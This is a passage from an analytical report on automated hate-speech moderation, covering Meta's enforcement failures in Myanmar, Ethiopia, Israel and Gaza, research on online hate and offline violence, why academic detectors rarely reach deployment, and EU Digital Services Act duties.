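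Facebook's internal reports show that it failed to stop the spread of hate speech against the Rohingya, according to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021). In an internal review quoted by TechCentral, an employee described "significant gaps" in how Facebook identified abuse in some countries at risk of violence. New America's *Meta's Missteps* names Myanmar and Ethiopia as high-risk countries where Facebook struggled to detect harmful speech. A leaked 2021 slideshow attributes the weakness of Facebook's systems outside the United States to poor local adaptation, too few classifiers in languages other than English, and too few people.

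These documents are strong evidence that Facebook failed to enforce its rules, but they don't show how much of the violence would have happened anyway. The UN mission called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and regretted that the company couldn't provide figures on hate speech for the country. Soldiers under orders may not have needed Facebook to persuade them, but years of dehumanising posts could still have made civilians more willing to join in or look away.

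In late 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, Facebook users posted attacks on Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and gunmen killed him outside his home soon afterwards. His son says he reported the posts and Facebook didn't act in time. The son and others sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. The court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case, but that ruling didn't decide whether the allegations are true.

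A court may be able to examine details of a single killing that national statistics don't capture, such as who saw the posts, when Facebook received the reports and whether the killers used the information. Even clear answers would apply only to that killing and wouldn't show how often such posts lead to violence.

### Attacks on refugees in Germany

Economists have tried to separate the effect of social media from that of existing hatred. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) studied attacks on refugees in Germany from 2015 to early 2017. They counted posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party. When these posts increased, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook, even compared with otherwise similar towns.

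Towns with many Facebook users may still differ in ways that affect their response to national events. Müller and Schwarz therefore also looked at weeks when Facebook or local internet access failed. Outages are unrelated to how a town feels about refugees, so if Facebook was spreading the violence, the link should weaken during them. They found that it largely disappeared.

This is the best evidence here that online hate causes some offline violence. But it comes from comparing towns and weeks, so it can't show which posts an attacker read. An outage also cuts off everything on Facebook, including private messages that people might use to organise an attack, so removing only the hateful posts could have a smaller effect.

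A later study by Rafael Jiménez-Durán, Müller and Schwarz comes closer to testing removal. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which took full effect in 2018, threatened large platforms with fines if they didn't promptly remove illegal posts after complaints. The researchers compared towns with more far-right Facebook users to towns with fewer, before and after the law. Attacks on refugees fell by about 1% more for each additional standard deviation of far-right social media use in a town. Posts about refugees also became less inflammatory.

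The comparison supports a causal claim only if the towns would have followed similar trends without the law. Attacks in towns with many far-right users might have fallen faster anyway as the refugee crisis passed. The estimate also reflects the effect of the whole law, including any posts that people decided not to write, and doesn't count the lawful posts that platforms may have removed to avoid a fine. A 1% difference is small, but it is still a reduction in violence, and we could hardly expect much more from a law that works through several companies' moderation systems.

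### What exposure does to people

Most harm from hate speech is probably much less severe than violence. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 55 studies published between 1996 and 2021. It analysed experiments separately from correlational studies, which only measure whether two things occur together.

Some results in the table are standardised differences. A value of 0.41 means that the averages of two groups differ by 0.41 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a difference of that size would mean that the average person who saw hateful material had a more negative view of the group it attacked than about 66% of those who hadn't seen it.

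| Outcome | Type of study | Difference or association | 95% confidence interval | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes towards protected groups | Experiments | 0.41 | 0.005 to 0.82 | 8 |
| Trust between groups | Experiments | −0.31 | −0.56 to −0.06 | 2 |
| Depressive symptoms | Experiments | 1.11 | 0.80 to 1.42 | 2 |
| Being a victim of hate or abuse | Correlational | 0.72 | 0.47 to 0.97 | 3 |
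| Violent behaviour offline | Correlational | 0.47 | 0.33 to 0.61 | 2 |
| Satisfaction with life | Correlational | −0.19 | −0.28 to −0.09 | 3 |

The experiments are evidence that exposure can change attitudes, although the confidence interval for negative attitudes almost reaches zero. Some of the experiments didn't assign people at random, which weakens the evidence. The estimated effect on depressive symptoms is very large but comes from only two experiments. It is also puzzling, because the same review found that exposure didn't produce negative emotions about the hateful content.

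The correlations are much harder to interpret. Violent people may look for hateful material, and people who face abuse may see more of it aimed at others. *Online racism, online mental health engagement, depression, and suicide risk* reports that online racism has been linked to depression and suicidal thoughts among young Black and Asian American adults, but adds that people who already have such thoughts may spend more time online. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish these explanations.

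Madriaza and colleagues found no increase in support for hateful content or political violence, and no direct effect on hate crimes. This seems to conflict with the German outage study. But few studies had measured hate crimes, and an effect that appears only in some towns during some weeks would be easy to miss, so I don't take the null result as evidence of safety.

They did find that hateful comments lead to more hate in later comments, though again from only two results. This fits the study of Facebook threads, where deleting a comment reduced later violations by other people. Removing a post may therefore prevent some exposure to hate beyond the post itself, but only if it happens before most people have seen the post.

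### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

A platform can remove too much in one language and too little in another. This happened on Facebook and Instagram during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. Meta's Oversight Board asked for an independent review of moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, and Meta commissioned one from BSR, the consultancy that had earlier examined Facebook's role in Myanmar.

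In September 2022, BSR reported more wrongful removals per user in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta's software also detected potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic. One reason was that Meta had a "hostile speech" classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew. Another was its policy on dangerous organisations, which partly follows US terrorism law. Hamas governed Gaza, so Palestinians who discussed their own government could easily break that policy.

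The review found that Meta left up more violating posts in Hebrew. It had no Hebrew classifier, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the fighting.

One missing classifier can cause both gaps, as an invented example shows. Suppose users write 100,000 posts in Arabic and 100,000 in Hebrew, and 300 in each language break the rules. An Arabic classifier catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts. If Meta removes every flagged post, it wrongly deletes 997 Arabic posts and misses 60 violations. Without a Hebrew classifier, it wrongly deletes no Hebrew posts but leaves up all 300 violations unless somebody reports them. So Hebrew speakers would face fewer wrongful removals, but Arabs targeted in Hebrew would get less protection.

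BSR also found that Meta had left up incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas, and had wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts. Jewish organisations had collected clearly antisemitic posts that stayed online.

Arabic differs greatly from place to place, and BSR thought Meta's classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic. The classifiers were trained partly on decisions made by people who didn't know the dialect, so they could learn those people's mistakes. Meta also may not have sent posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. On peak days, Meta received up to ten times the usual number of cases, and it had too few reviewers in both languages.

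Some mistakes had little to do with classifiers. A contractor added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a block list after finding the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, on a US Treasury list. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, from search results.

Each wrongful removal also counted as a strike against the user, and enough strikes made an account harder to find or reduced the reach of its later posts. The strikes remained unless the user successfully appealed. BSR judged that these errors were especially serious for journalists and activists during a conflict, and that Meta's actions had harmed Palestinians' ability to share what was happening to them.

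The review combines evidence of enforced decisions with a judgement about their effects on people's rights. It did not measure how many people missed a warning or failed to reach an audience, and it had no reliable figures for how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules. Those figures matter because a fair system would remove more posts in a language where violations were more common. BSR found no intentional bias, but it found policies and practices that affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

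### Lower thresholds after October 7

Meta had a Hebrew classifier by the next war, but the failures continued. The Intercept (2023) reported that Facebook had carried an advertisement calling for the murder of a pro-Palestinian activist.

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, violent and graphic posts surged, so Meta lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers for hate speech, incitement and bullying removed content. According to the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, the change covered posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. Meta put safety first, accepting that it would wrongly remove more posts in order to miss fewer violations while it was short of reviewers. The change was supposed to be temporary, but Meta had not restored the old thresholds by December 11.

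The Board didn't give the numbers. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta lowered the threshold for offensive content in the region from 80% to 40%, and then to 25% for Palestinian areas. If the scores were true probabilities, the cost rule would imply that Meta went from treating a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a missed violation to treating it as a third as bad.

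But the company may not have changed its priorities that much. When hateful posts become more common, the same score means a higher probability of hate. If the odds of hate triple, a score that used to mean a 25% chance of hate now means a 50% chance. A Meta spokesperson defended the lower Palestinian threshold by saying that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules. That could justify some difference in thresholds, provided Meta measured violations accurately. If its reviewers or classifiers were misreading Palestinian Arabic, their mistakes would make violations look more common and seem to justify an even lower threshold.

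The Oversight Board's two cases show the harm automated removal could do in this period, though neither involved the hate speech classifier. One concerned a video of a woman begging Hamas kidnappers for her life. The user posted it to raise awareness of the attack, but Meta's software removed it under a ban on footage of terrorist attacks. The other concerned a post showing Palestinians, including children, killed or injured at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. According to the Board, automated systems removed the post and rejected the user's appeal.

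The Board accepted that removing all hostage videos was reasonable in the first week, when Hamas might have used them to threaten or humiliate people. Families then began to share the videos to ask for the hostages' release. Meta allowed this for selected accounts from about October 20 but didn't extend the exception to everyone until November 16, so in the meantime the rule silenced other people who wanted to help the hostages. The Board thought Meta took too long to extend the exception.

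Human Rights Watch collected examples of wrongful enforcement across social media that October and November, mostly on Facebook and Instagram. It asked for cases involving any view of the conflict, then excluded posts that might incite violence or lacked enough evidence. Of the 1,050 cases that remained, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one supported Israel. The cases are evidence of many mistaken decisions, but they can't be used to estimate the ratio between the two sides, because people chose whether to respond. Human Rights Watch warns that its cases may not represent all removals and acknowledges that Meta allowed a great deal of pro-Palestinian speech.

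Meta's checks on its own mistakes remained unequal across languages. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) cites documents from that spring describing a system in which experts scored the accuracy of moderation in languages including Arabic, but not Hebrew. A former employee blamed a shortage of Hebrew-speaking reviewers, while Meta said it had other ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew. Without a comparable score, outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier fixed the Hebrew problem or only led to more removals.

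In the same documents, Meta told moderators to remove "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but allow "boycott Arab stores". The company explained that calls for boycotts based on nationality were usually political protest. Nadim Nashif of 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, objected that Arabs come from many countries and aren't equivalent to the citizens of one state. Even if a classifier applied Meta's rule perfectly, people who reject the rule would still consider some of its decisions errors.

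In November 2024, Meta started sending Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand their dialect. Meta (2025) expects this to reduce mistakes but gives no before-and-after figures. It turned down BSR's recommendation to start tracking hate speech by the group attacked, citing limited resources. In *Meta's Role in Amplifying Harmful Content During Genocide in Gaza*, 7amleh continues to accuse the company of leaving up incitement in Hebrew while censoring Palestinians.

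### Which error people think is worse

People who worry more about removing too little usually point to violence, because a killing can't be undone, while a deleted post can be restored. Meta used a version of this argument when it lowered its thresholds in October 2023. The argument is strongest for calls to attack particular people, where one missed post may be enough to lead to violence. It is much weaker for sour remarks about immigrants, and the evidence on exposure suggests that these do harm mainly through repetition.

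Those who worry more about over-removal reply that the posts a platform deletes in a crisis may also protect people. The posts may contain a warning, evidence of a crime or an appeal for a hostage's release, and restoring them weeks later may be useless. BSR considered wrongful penalties more harmful during the fighting for this reason. Concern about wrongful removals was also a reason for Facebook's high threshold for automatic removal in 2021 and for Meta's 2025 rollback.

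Some people object to both errors because the same groups can bear them. Davidson and colleagues point out that a biased system may punish members of a targeted group for their own speech and also fail to act against their abusers. For a Black user in that position, lowering the threshold brings more wrongful removals, while raising it brings more abuse. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* notes that poor understanding of language and context can cause both over- and under-enforcement. Better dialect data and reviewers who know the language could reduce both errors.

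Companies also have a less principled reason to worry more about wrongful removals, which is that they are easier to count. BSR found that Meta had no specific measure of under-enforcement because it was so hard to measure. People whose posts are deleted know about it and can complain, while someone who never sees the post that led to an attack can't report it. A company that judges its moderators by the mistakes it can count will therefore tend to focus on wrongful removals until a massacre or a public scandal exposes the posts it missed.

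## Why does so little detection research reach deployment?

Academics have published many papers on detecting hate speech. In June 2024, a search for the term in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, returned 6,570 results. But few of the classifiers in these papers seem to have reached anyone who makes moderation decisions.

### Signs of a gap

For *Is hate speech detection the solution the world wants?*, Parker and Ruths (2023) searched computing databases for work on hate speech and offensive language. Almost 90% of the papers they found were only about automated detection. To find out whether governments, nonprofits and platforms were as interested in it, they looked for English-language texts in which these groups discussed how to respond to online hate, such as laws, policy proposals and company blog posts, and found only 35.

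For each text, Parker and Ruths noted who does the harm, who suffers it, who finds the hateful content, who responds and who makes the rules. In its plan, for example, the Liberal Party of Canada blamed platforms for the harm and put the government in charge of the rules, but didn't mention how anyone would find hate speech. Tumblr's guidelines left finding it to users. Parker and Ruths would also have recorded what each text proposed to do with automated detection, but the texts contained too little about it. Platforms sometimes mentioned detection software, usually without technical details. When nonprofits named a villain, it was more often a government or platform that spied on people or censored them than a person who posted hate.

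This shows that few people outside computer science discuss detection in public, not that few use it. Facebook's software was finding nearly all the hate speech the company removed, whatever its public guidelines said about the technology. The study is better evidence about governments and nonprofits, which have less reason to keep such tools secret.

In *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?*, Wong (2024) rated 48 detection systems published between 2016 and 2020 against eight principles for responsible language technology. Most of the developers had released their training data but taken no further steps. Forty-six of the systems did not meet the criterion for accountability, which requires human oversight of a system's development, such as design work with affected people or approval from an ethics board. The other two met it only in part. By contrast, 39 systems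 fully met the criterion for reliability, which depended mostly on published documentation.

Wong also looked at who cites this research. The most cited paper, the source of the widely used 2017 dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, had 2,861 citations in Google Scholar but only two in Overton, a database of policy documents from 188 countries.

The ratings are Wong's alone, based on public documents, and a paper that doesn't mention an ethics review may still have had one. Many of the 48 "systems" were datasets, which their makers may have intended only for other researchers. The citation count can't detect commercial use, since engineers who use a dataset have no reason to write a policy document about it. All 48 systems predate the current language models. Still, if charities or public bodies had been using these systems regularly, Wong would probably have found more evidence of it.

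### Labels that nobody enforces

One possible reason is that researchers and platforms work on different problems. *Detecting Abusive Language on Online Platforms* (Nakov, Nayak and colleagues, 2021) compared academic research with the rules of ten companies and sites, from Facebook and Amazon to the dating app Bumble and a medical forum. The rules covered 19 kinds of content, including illegal goods, human trafficking and revenge porn, but hate speech was by far the most studied task in research on abusive language.

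Later work describes a similar imbalance. *Demarked* summarises a comparison of research with platform policies, which found plenty of work on misinformation and political propaganda but very little on sexual solicitation and graphic content. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (2024), citing a 2023 paper by Arora and colleagues, lists illicit drugs as another neglected subject.

Hate speech is one of the well-researched subjects, so this imbalance can't explain why platforms don't use the research on it. The categories researchers use within hate speech matter more. A typical dataset sorts posts into hateful, offensive and neither, but a moderator at Meta has to know which tier of the policy an attack belongs to, and a prosecutor has to know which statute it breaks. If a classifier labels the loan post hateful, the moderator still has to work out which tier applies.

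Nakov and colleagues consider unlawful content the most important mismatch between research and platforms' needs. Platforms have to remove it, but detection models classify text only by its meaning, without accounting for each country's laws. They want researchers to use finer categories that correspond to specific points in platforms' policies. Most of them were affiliated with CheckStep, a company that sells moderation tools, so they were well placed to know what platforms need but also had a commercial interest in the subject.

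Switching to a language model that is given the policy doesn't completely remove the mismatch, because the platform still needs labelled posts to test whether the model applies its rules correctly. Labels made under a different definition are as poorly suited to testing as they were to training.

### Good results on the wrong test

Researchers usually test a classifier on posts set aside from the dataset they trained it on. This works only if the posts it will be used on resemble that dataset. Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, give three reasons why they probably won't: datasets define hate speech differently, random samples contain so little of it that researchers look in places where it is more common, and online language changes quickly. Tonneau and colleagues' poor results on random tweets suggest that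 this mismatch matters a great deal in practice.

In 2023, for example, the Disinformation Project, an independent research group, reported that online hate against LGBTQ+ people in New Zealand had increased and become harsher. In *Stronger Together*, Wong (2025) tried to measure the increase with a classifier trained on the 2017 dataset, whose makers had collected tweets by searching Twitter for 178 words and phrases. About 77% of the dataset's roughly 25,000 tweets are labelled offensive, 6% hate speech and 17% neither.

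The classifier correctly labeled 89% of the tweets set aside for testing. Wong then ran it on about 1.2 million English tweets, 10,000 a month from each of New Zealand and the United States from June 2018 to May 2023, and it found no hate speech. At the prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues measured for English, about 2,300 of those tweets would have been hateful. The 89% accuracy did not rule out this failure, because a classifier that never used the label "hate speech" could still be right about as many as 94% of the tweets in the dataset.

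Wong then adapted the model to New Zealand by training it on 50,000 local tweets. It now found between 486 and 588 hateful tweets a year in a larger sample, with no upward trend. The Disinformation Project could still be right, because it relied largely on qualitative accounts from several platforms, and hate may have grown on the messaging app Telegram but not on Twitter. But a policymaker couldn't have learned from this classifier whether hate was increasing.

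Even a realistic test may not measure what a platform needs to know. Researchers often compare classifiers by a single number, the F1 score. The two classifiers in this invented example have the same F1 score on a set that contains 200 hateful posts:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 160 | 100 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 160 | 25 |
| Precision | 50% | 80% |
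| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| F1 score | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Posts for moderators to read | 320 | 125 |
| Cost of mistakes if software removes every flagged post | 680 | 200 |

In the last row, a wrongful removal counts as four times as bad as a missed hateful post. A platform that removes posts automatically should clearly choose B. A platform whose moderators have time to read 320 posts may prefer A, which finds 60 more hateful posts. Readers can't see this difference in a paper that reports only the F1 score, because A and B have the same F1.

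The labels a test set treats as correct are also open to question. Fortuna and colleagues object to treating a majority vote among annotators as the truth. If three annotators agree that cats are better than dogs, their agreement shows only that they share a preference.

### Data, careers and secrecy

Researchers often use unrealistic data because they can't get anything better. Most public datasets come from Twitter, as Nakov and colleagues note, probably because it used to let researchers collect posts easily. These datasets seldom include the thread, the author's history or the moderator's decision. Tonneau and colleagues needed 1.6 million labels to study one ordinary day, the largest manual annotation project in hate speech research. Hartmann and colleagues report that access to platform data has become worse since 2024.

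Academic careers may also discourage the work needed for deployment. Parker and Ruths argue that journals and conferences encourage new detection methods by publishing them without much concern for how anyone would use them. They concede that studying the whole problem would slow publication and that their own work has been part of the trend. Hartmann and colleagues complain that universities treat building and maintaining shared tools as service work, not research. These are the impressions of people in the field, and nobody cited here has measured the effect on careers. But they fit Wong's ratings, in which systems did best on documentation, which peer reviewers can check, and worst on work with the people they are supposed to protect.

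Some research may be in use without outsiders knowing. Singhal and colleagues found that most platforms don't disclose the details of their detection tools. One exception is Facebook's disclosed use of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, language models whose designs researchers at Google and Facebook had published. The research that reached deployment there was general research on language, which Facebook could combine with its own labels.

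A company of Meta's size has little use for an academic dataset. In late 2021, its reviewers handled about 80 times as many items a day as the 2017 dataset has tweets. Not all of those items concerned hate speech, but the reviewers were applying Meta's own rules to posts on its platforms.

Academic classifiers could be more useful to a charity, a small forum or a public body that has no data of its own. But these organisations may have no one who can turn published code into a working tool, and most papers don't specify who would use one.

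### A detector for the Finnish elections

A project in Finland did have an intended user. Before the April 2017 municipal elections, a nonprofit decided to monitor candidates' social media posts for hate speech. It recruited another nonprofit, a software company, researchers from two universities and the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, a government office. Laaksonen, Haapoja and colleagues (2020) describe the project in *The Datafication of Hate*, mostly from their own experience on the team.

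The plan was for software to score the candidates' public posts each day. Lawyers at the Ombudsman's office would then check the posts with the highest scores and decide whether any called for action. All the political parties knew about the monitoring. The project had no funding of its own, so the partners did the work alongside their other duties.

The team had no Finnish detector it could use, so it had to build one. It took training messages from political Facebook groups and a large discussion forum, partly by searching for words about minorities that the police had used to find hate crimes in their records. Annotators rated each message from 0 (neutral) to 3 (clear hate speech). Four of them spent almost six hours on practice batches before they agreed well enough to work alone. One had never seen a Finnish nickname for people of colour and thought a message that used it was about a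 particular man. The team had also planned to label which of 14 groups each message attacked, but gave up because rating severity was already taking too long.

The team tested eight combinations of methods and chose one that used word counts, mainly because it ranked messages well. Its precision on the test messages was 79% and its recall was 31%. The published results imply that about 28% of those messages were hate speech.

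In the month before the election, the software scored 26,618 posts from 6,400 Facebook pages and 1,308 Twitter accounts. The results were:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts the software classified as hate speech | 205 |
| Posts that called for further measures after human review | 5 |
| Posts that came close to being hate speech | 43 |
| Letters to parties about their candidates | 2 |
| Posts reported to the police | 1 |

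A person, not the software, found the post that the Ombudsman's office reported to the police. Even if the software flagged all five serious posts, only about 2% of its 205 flags were worth acting on. Including the 43 borderline posts, the share would be at most 23%.

The low precision isn't surprising, because only about 0.02% of the candidates' posts warranted action, while 28% of the test messages were labelled as hate speech. The training messages also came from ordinary people, and politicians may write differently when they are asking for votes.

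The representative of the Ombudsman's office said the software flagged too much and missed too much, and that "it couldn't be trusted in any way". The lawyers therefore had to read many more posts than they had expected. The team had left judgments about context to them, but the posts came in a spreadsheet without names or links, which made it harder to look up the surrounding discussion. One of the nonprofits had imagined a dashboard that would show the level of anger in the campaign.

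The software may not have been necessary. At 100 posts an hour, the rate that Tonneau and colleagues assumed for tweets, one person would need about 266 hours to read all 26,618 posts. Two full-time readers could have finished during the campaign, though long Facebook posts would have slowed them down.

The project drew far more attention than its results deserved when it became public. Participants received death threats, and much of the anger was aimed at the Ombudsman's staff. A politician from the nationalist Finns Party put an official question to the minister of justice. Critics called the project the thought police, and one anonymous commenter called the software an "opinion algorithm" that reflected whatever its makers considered hateful. Laaksonen and colleagues admit that the project's most visible result may have been more hate speech.

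The detector failed even though it had a user, a decision to support and access to the posts. The remaining obstacles were unsuitable training data, too little time and no budget. The software improved during the month as the team retrained it on the lawyers' decisions, and a longer project might have produced something useful. A current language model would very likely handle Finnish better than a system that counts words. But greater accuracy wouldn't have satisfied people who objected to a government office monitoring candidates at all.

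### The detector that people did use

The major exception is Perspective API, Jigsaw's free service for scoring text for toxicity. It grew out of research with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, and Jigsaw launched it in 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

Hartmann and colleagues attribute Perspective API's success partly to timing, because governments had begun to press platforms to act on abuse. The API was also easy to use. A customer sent in text and got a score in about a tenth of a second, for free and without training a model. It had Google's backing and better documentation than most commercial tools, and it eventually covered 18 languages.

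Perspective API had many of the weaknesses of other detectors. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but its annotators could apply the label to comments that met only one condition. An early version gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man". Jigsaw published that failure and later held a public competition to reduce such bias. In another test, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

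People used Jigsaw's tool despite these flaws. A rough score is enough for a newspaper deciding which comments to read first, and the tool's definition of toxicity suited a comment section better than one taken from criminal law would have. Jigsaw also kept the service running for almost a decade, whereas most academic developers published their data and moved on to another paper.

Researchers also came to depend on Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers tested the system itself in 83 of them and used it as a measuring tool in another 140: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter the training data of language models, and 61 to evaluate what such models wrote.

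Researchers sometimes used Perspective API for several of these purposes at once. If they remove everything it scores as toxic from a language model's training data and then use it to grade the model, the grade can't reveal the tool's mistakes. For instance, if the filter wrongly removes African-American English, the model has less of that dialect to learn from and then gets a good grade for not producing it.

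Jigsaw is closing Perspective API at the end of 2026 and says there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind. It stopped taking access requests in February. Some users have already replaced the API. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a representative of Discourse, which makes forum software, says its customers use a language-model feature that they can adapt to their own community.

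Perspective API, the most widely adopted detector to come out of this research, will disappear because the company running it lost interest. Researchers will find it especially hard to replace, because they need to compare new results with old ones. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that future tools can at least be compared with it, and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave annotators.

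### Research that platforms don't need to adopt

Detection research can be useful even if no platform deploys it. Researchers who study hate speech detection have produced much of what outsiders know about moderation, including Hartmann and colleagues' audit of commercial services and Tonneau and colleagues' study of Twitter's enforcement. A company has little reason to adopt research that exposes its failures, so counting deployments undervalues this work.

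But these audits relied more on labelled posts than on academic classifiers. The estimate of how many hateful tweets Twitter removed came from human labels, and the auditors of commercial services needed labelled datasets to find the services' mistakes. The datasets may be more useful to outsiders than the classifiers trained on them.

A rough classifier can still help to measure hate speech, because measurement doesn't require it to be right about each post. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts, and human checks show that 19% of its flags are correct and that it catches 80% of hateful posts. The total number of hateful posts is then about

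1,000 × 0.19 ÷ 0.80 = 238

Deleting those 1,000 posts would be a serious mistake, but the estimate could still be quite accurate. However, both percentages change with the platform, the language and the year, so someone has to keep paying for new labels. Researchers who skip that step can get badly misleading results. In one comparison of Perspective API's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, the API's F1 score did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

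### Starting with the person who acts

Researchers also defend detection as a first step towards counterspeech, since a charity can't reply to posts it hasn't found. But *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 computing studies on counterspeech and found much the same gap. Nearly half reused existing datasets, and two-thirds of those relied on one family of datasets that researchers had begun to build with nonprofit workers in 2019. Later researchers seldom involved such workers. In 26 of the studies, the people who labelled or judged the replies were the authors or other academics.

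Dinkar and colleagues then held discussion groups with five British organisations that work against online abuse of women. They showed them real hateful posts and asked how they would respond. The participants wanted to know many things that the research datasets leave out:

| What they asked about | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| When the post appeared | Replying to an old post can bring it new attention |
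| How many people have seen or shared it | A reply may not be worth the risk to the person who writes it |
| How many followers the author has | Sarcasm may suit an influential account, while a young person at risk of radicalisation may respond better to kindness |
| Whether the author knows the target | Abuse by an acquaintance may be part of a campaign to isolate someone |
| Who the reply is for | The target may need support, while bystanders may need information |

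Some of the organisations have strict rules against engaging with abusers. One group also insisted that any automatic reply make clear that a machine wrote it.

Five organisations that all work on the same kind of abuse can't represent everyone who opposes hate speech, and the study didn't test whether their advice makes replies more effective. But it shows how different a useful tool might be from a standard classifier. If the loan post were two years old and had eleven views, one of these organisations might well ignore it, however hateful it was. A tool that reported each post's age and number of views might help more than a slightly better score, and platforms already have both figures.

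Other proposals begin with the people who will use the result. Parker and Ruths suggest that computer scientists work with a nonprofit to study hate in one community and develop replies to it. Researchers could also help platforms design systems in which users moderate their own communities, which might not need a detector at all. Papers that propose a detector should evaluate the effects of using it, and journals and conferences should ask for this. Fortuna and colleagues want researchers to state which groups a model is meant to protect and in which country or culture its definition applies.

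Projects that deploy detection tools need to last longer than a typical study. Laaksonen and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, with trained people who know the local slurs and the law regularly supplying new labels. Hartmann and colleagues want several institutions to share the funding of tools that the field depends on, so that no single institution can end a service by leaving. One precedent is Dynabench, a testing platform for AI models that began inside Meta and moved to the nonprofit MLCommons in 2022. Hartmann and colleagues haven't worked out what a replacement for Perspective API would cost, and they acknowledge that research grants usually run out long before such a tool stops needing maintenance.

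The Finnish project could have tested its detector against the Ombudsman's actual decision with fairly little work. The candidates wrote nearly 900 posts a day, which one person could read in about nine hours. For the first week, one lawyer could have read everything while another read only the 100 posts with the highest scores. If the second lawyer had found nearly all the posts that called for action, the software would have saved about eight hours of work a day. If not, the Ombudsman would have known within a week to stop using it.

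## Who answers for the decision?

Suppose a Facebook reviewer removes the loan post, and its author wants to know who is responsible. Everyone involved may have a truthful account of their part. The engineers who built the model can say that it only produced a score of 0.62. The team that chose the thresholds can say they sent posts with such scores to a person because they didn't trust software to decide them. The reviewer works for an outside contractor, had perhaps 20 seconds, and had to apply a rule that leaves some room for treating "someone who can be deported" as a national origin. The people who wrote the rule can say they meant it more narrowly.

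Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. It gets worse when several companies share the work. A small forum may buy its scores from one supplier and its reviewers' time from another. When it removes the wrong post, it can blame either supplier, and the one that sold the scores can reply that the forum chose the threshold. Replacing the reviewer with a language model removes one person who might be responsible, but adds the company that trained the model and whoever wrote the prompt.

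In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. People are accountable if they have to explain and justify their conduct to someone who can question and judge them, and may face consequences. By this definition, the reviewer is accountable to a supervisor and the engineers to their managers. None of them is accountable to the person who wrote the loan post, or to an immigrant who reported it. European and British law therefore put the duty on the platform, whoever built the model or employs the reviewer. The company can settle privately which of its staff or suppliers was at fault.

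### What EU law requires

Under the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a platform generally becomes liable for an illegal post only when it knows about the post and fails to act quickly. Most of the duties below concern how a platform makes and explains its decisions, and several also cover posts that are legal but break the platform's own rules. Small companies are exempt from some of these duties.

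| Article | What the platform must do | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 42 | Publish regular reports on moderation, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools (by EU language, for the largest platforms) | Anyone |
| 16 | Make it easy to report illegal content, decide on each report with care, and tell the person the result | Anyone |
| 17 and 24 | Give reasons for restricting a post or account, and send them, without personal data, to a public database | The affected user, and anyone who searches the database |
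| 20 | Accept complaints for at least six months, and not decide them by automation alone | Users whose posts it restricted, and people who reported illegal content |
| 21 | Engage with certified out-of-court dispute bodies | The same people |
| 22 | Give priority to reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers" | Expert organisations that a national regulator has approved |

The loan post is almost certainly lawful, so Articles 16 and 22 won't help someone who wants it removed. But if Facebook removes it, its author can ask for reasons, complain to Facebook, and then go to a dispute body.

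A platform can calculate its error rate in several ways. Suppose it removes 10,000 posts as hate speech, users appeal 1,000 of the removals, and it restores 300 of those posts. It has overturned 30% of the appealed removals and 3% of all removals. If specialists then recheck a random sample of all the removals and find that 9% of the sample was wrongly removed, the platform has three error rates for the same system. None of them includes the hate speech that the system missed.

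Readers often can't tell which kind of figure they have. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reviews earlier research and concludes that many platforms don't explain how they compile the statistics in their reports. The law doesn't require a breakdown by policy either, so an accuracy figure for German may combine hate speech with spam and nudity.

### 4.7 billion explanations

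Under Article 17, a statement of reasons must give the restriction, the facts the platform relied on, whether it used automation, the rule, why the content falls under that rule, and how the user can challenge the decision. The public database listed more than 4.7 billion of these statements on November 16, 2026.

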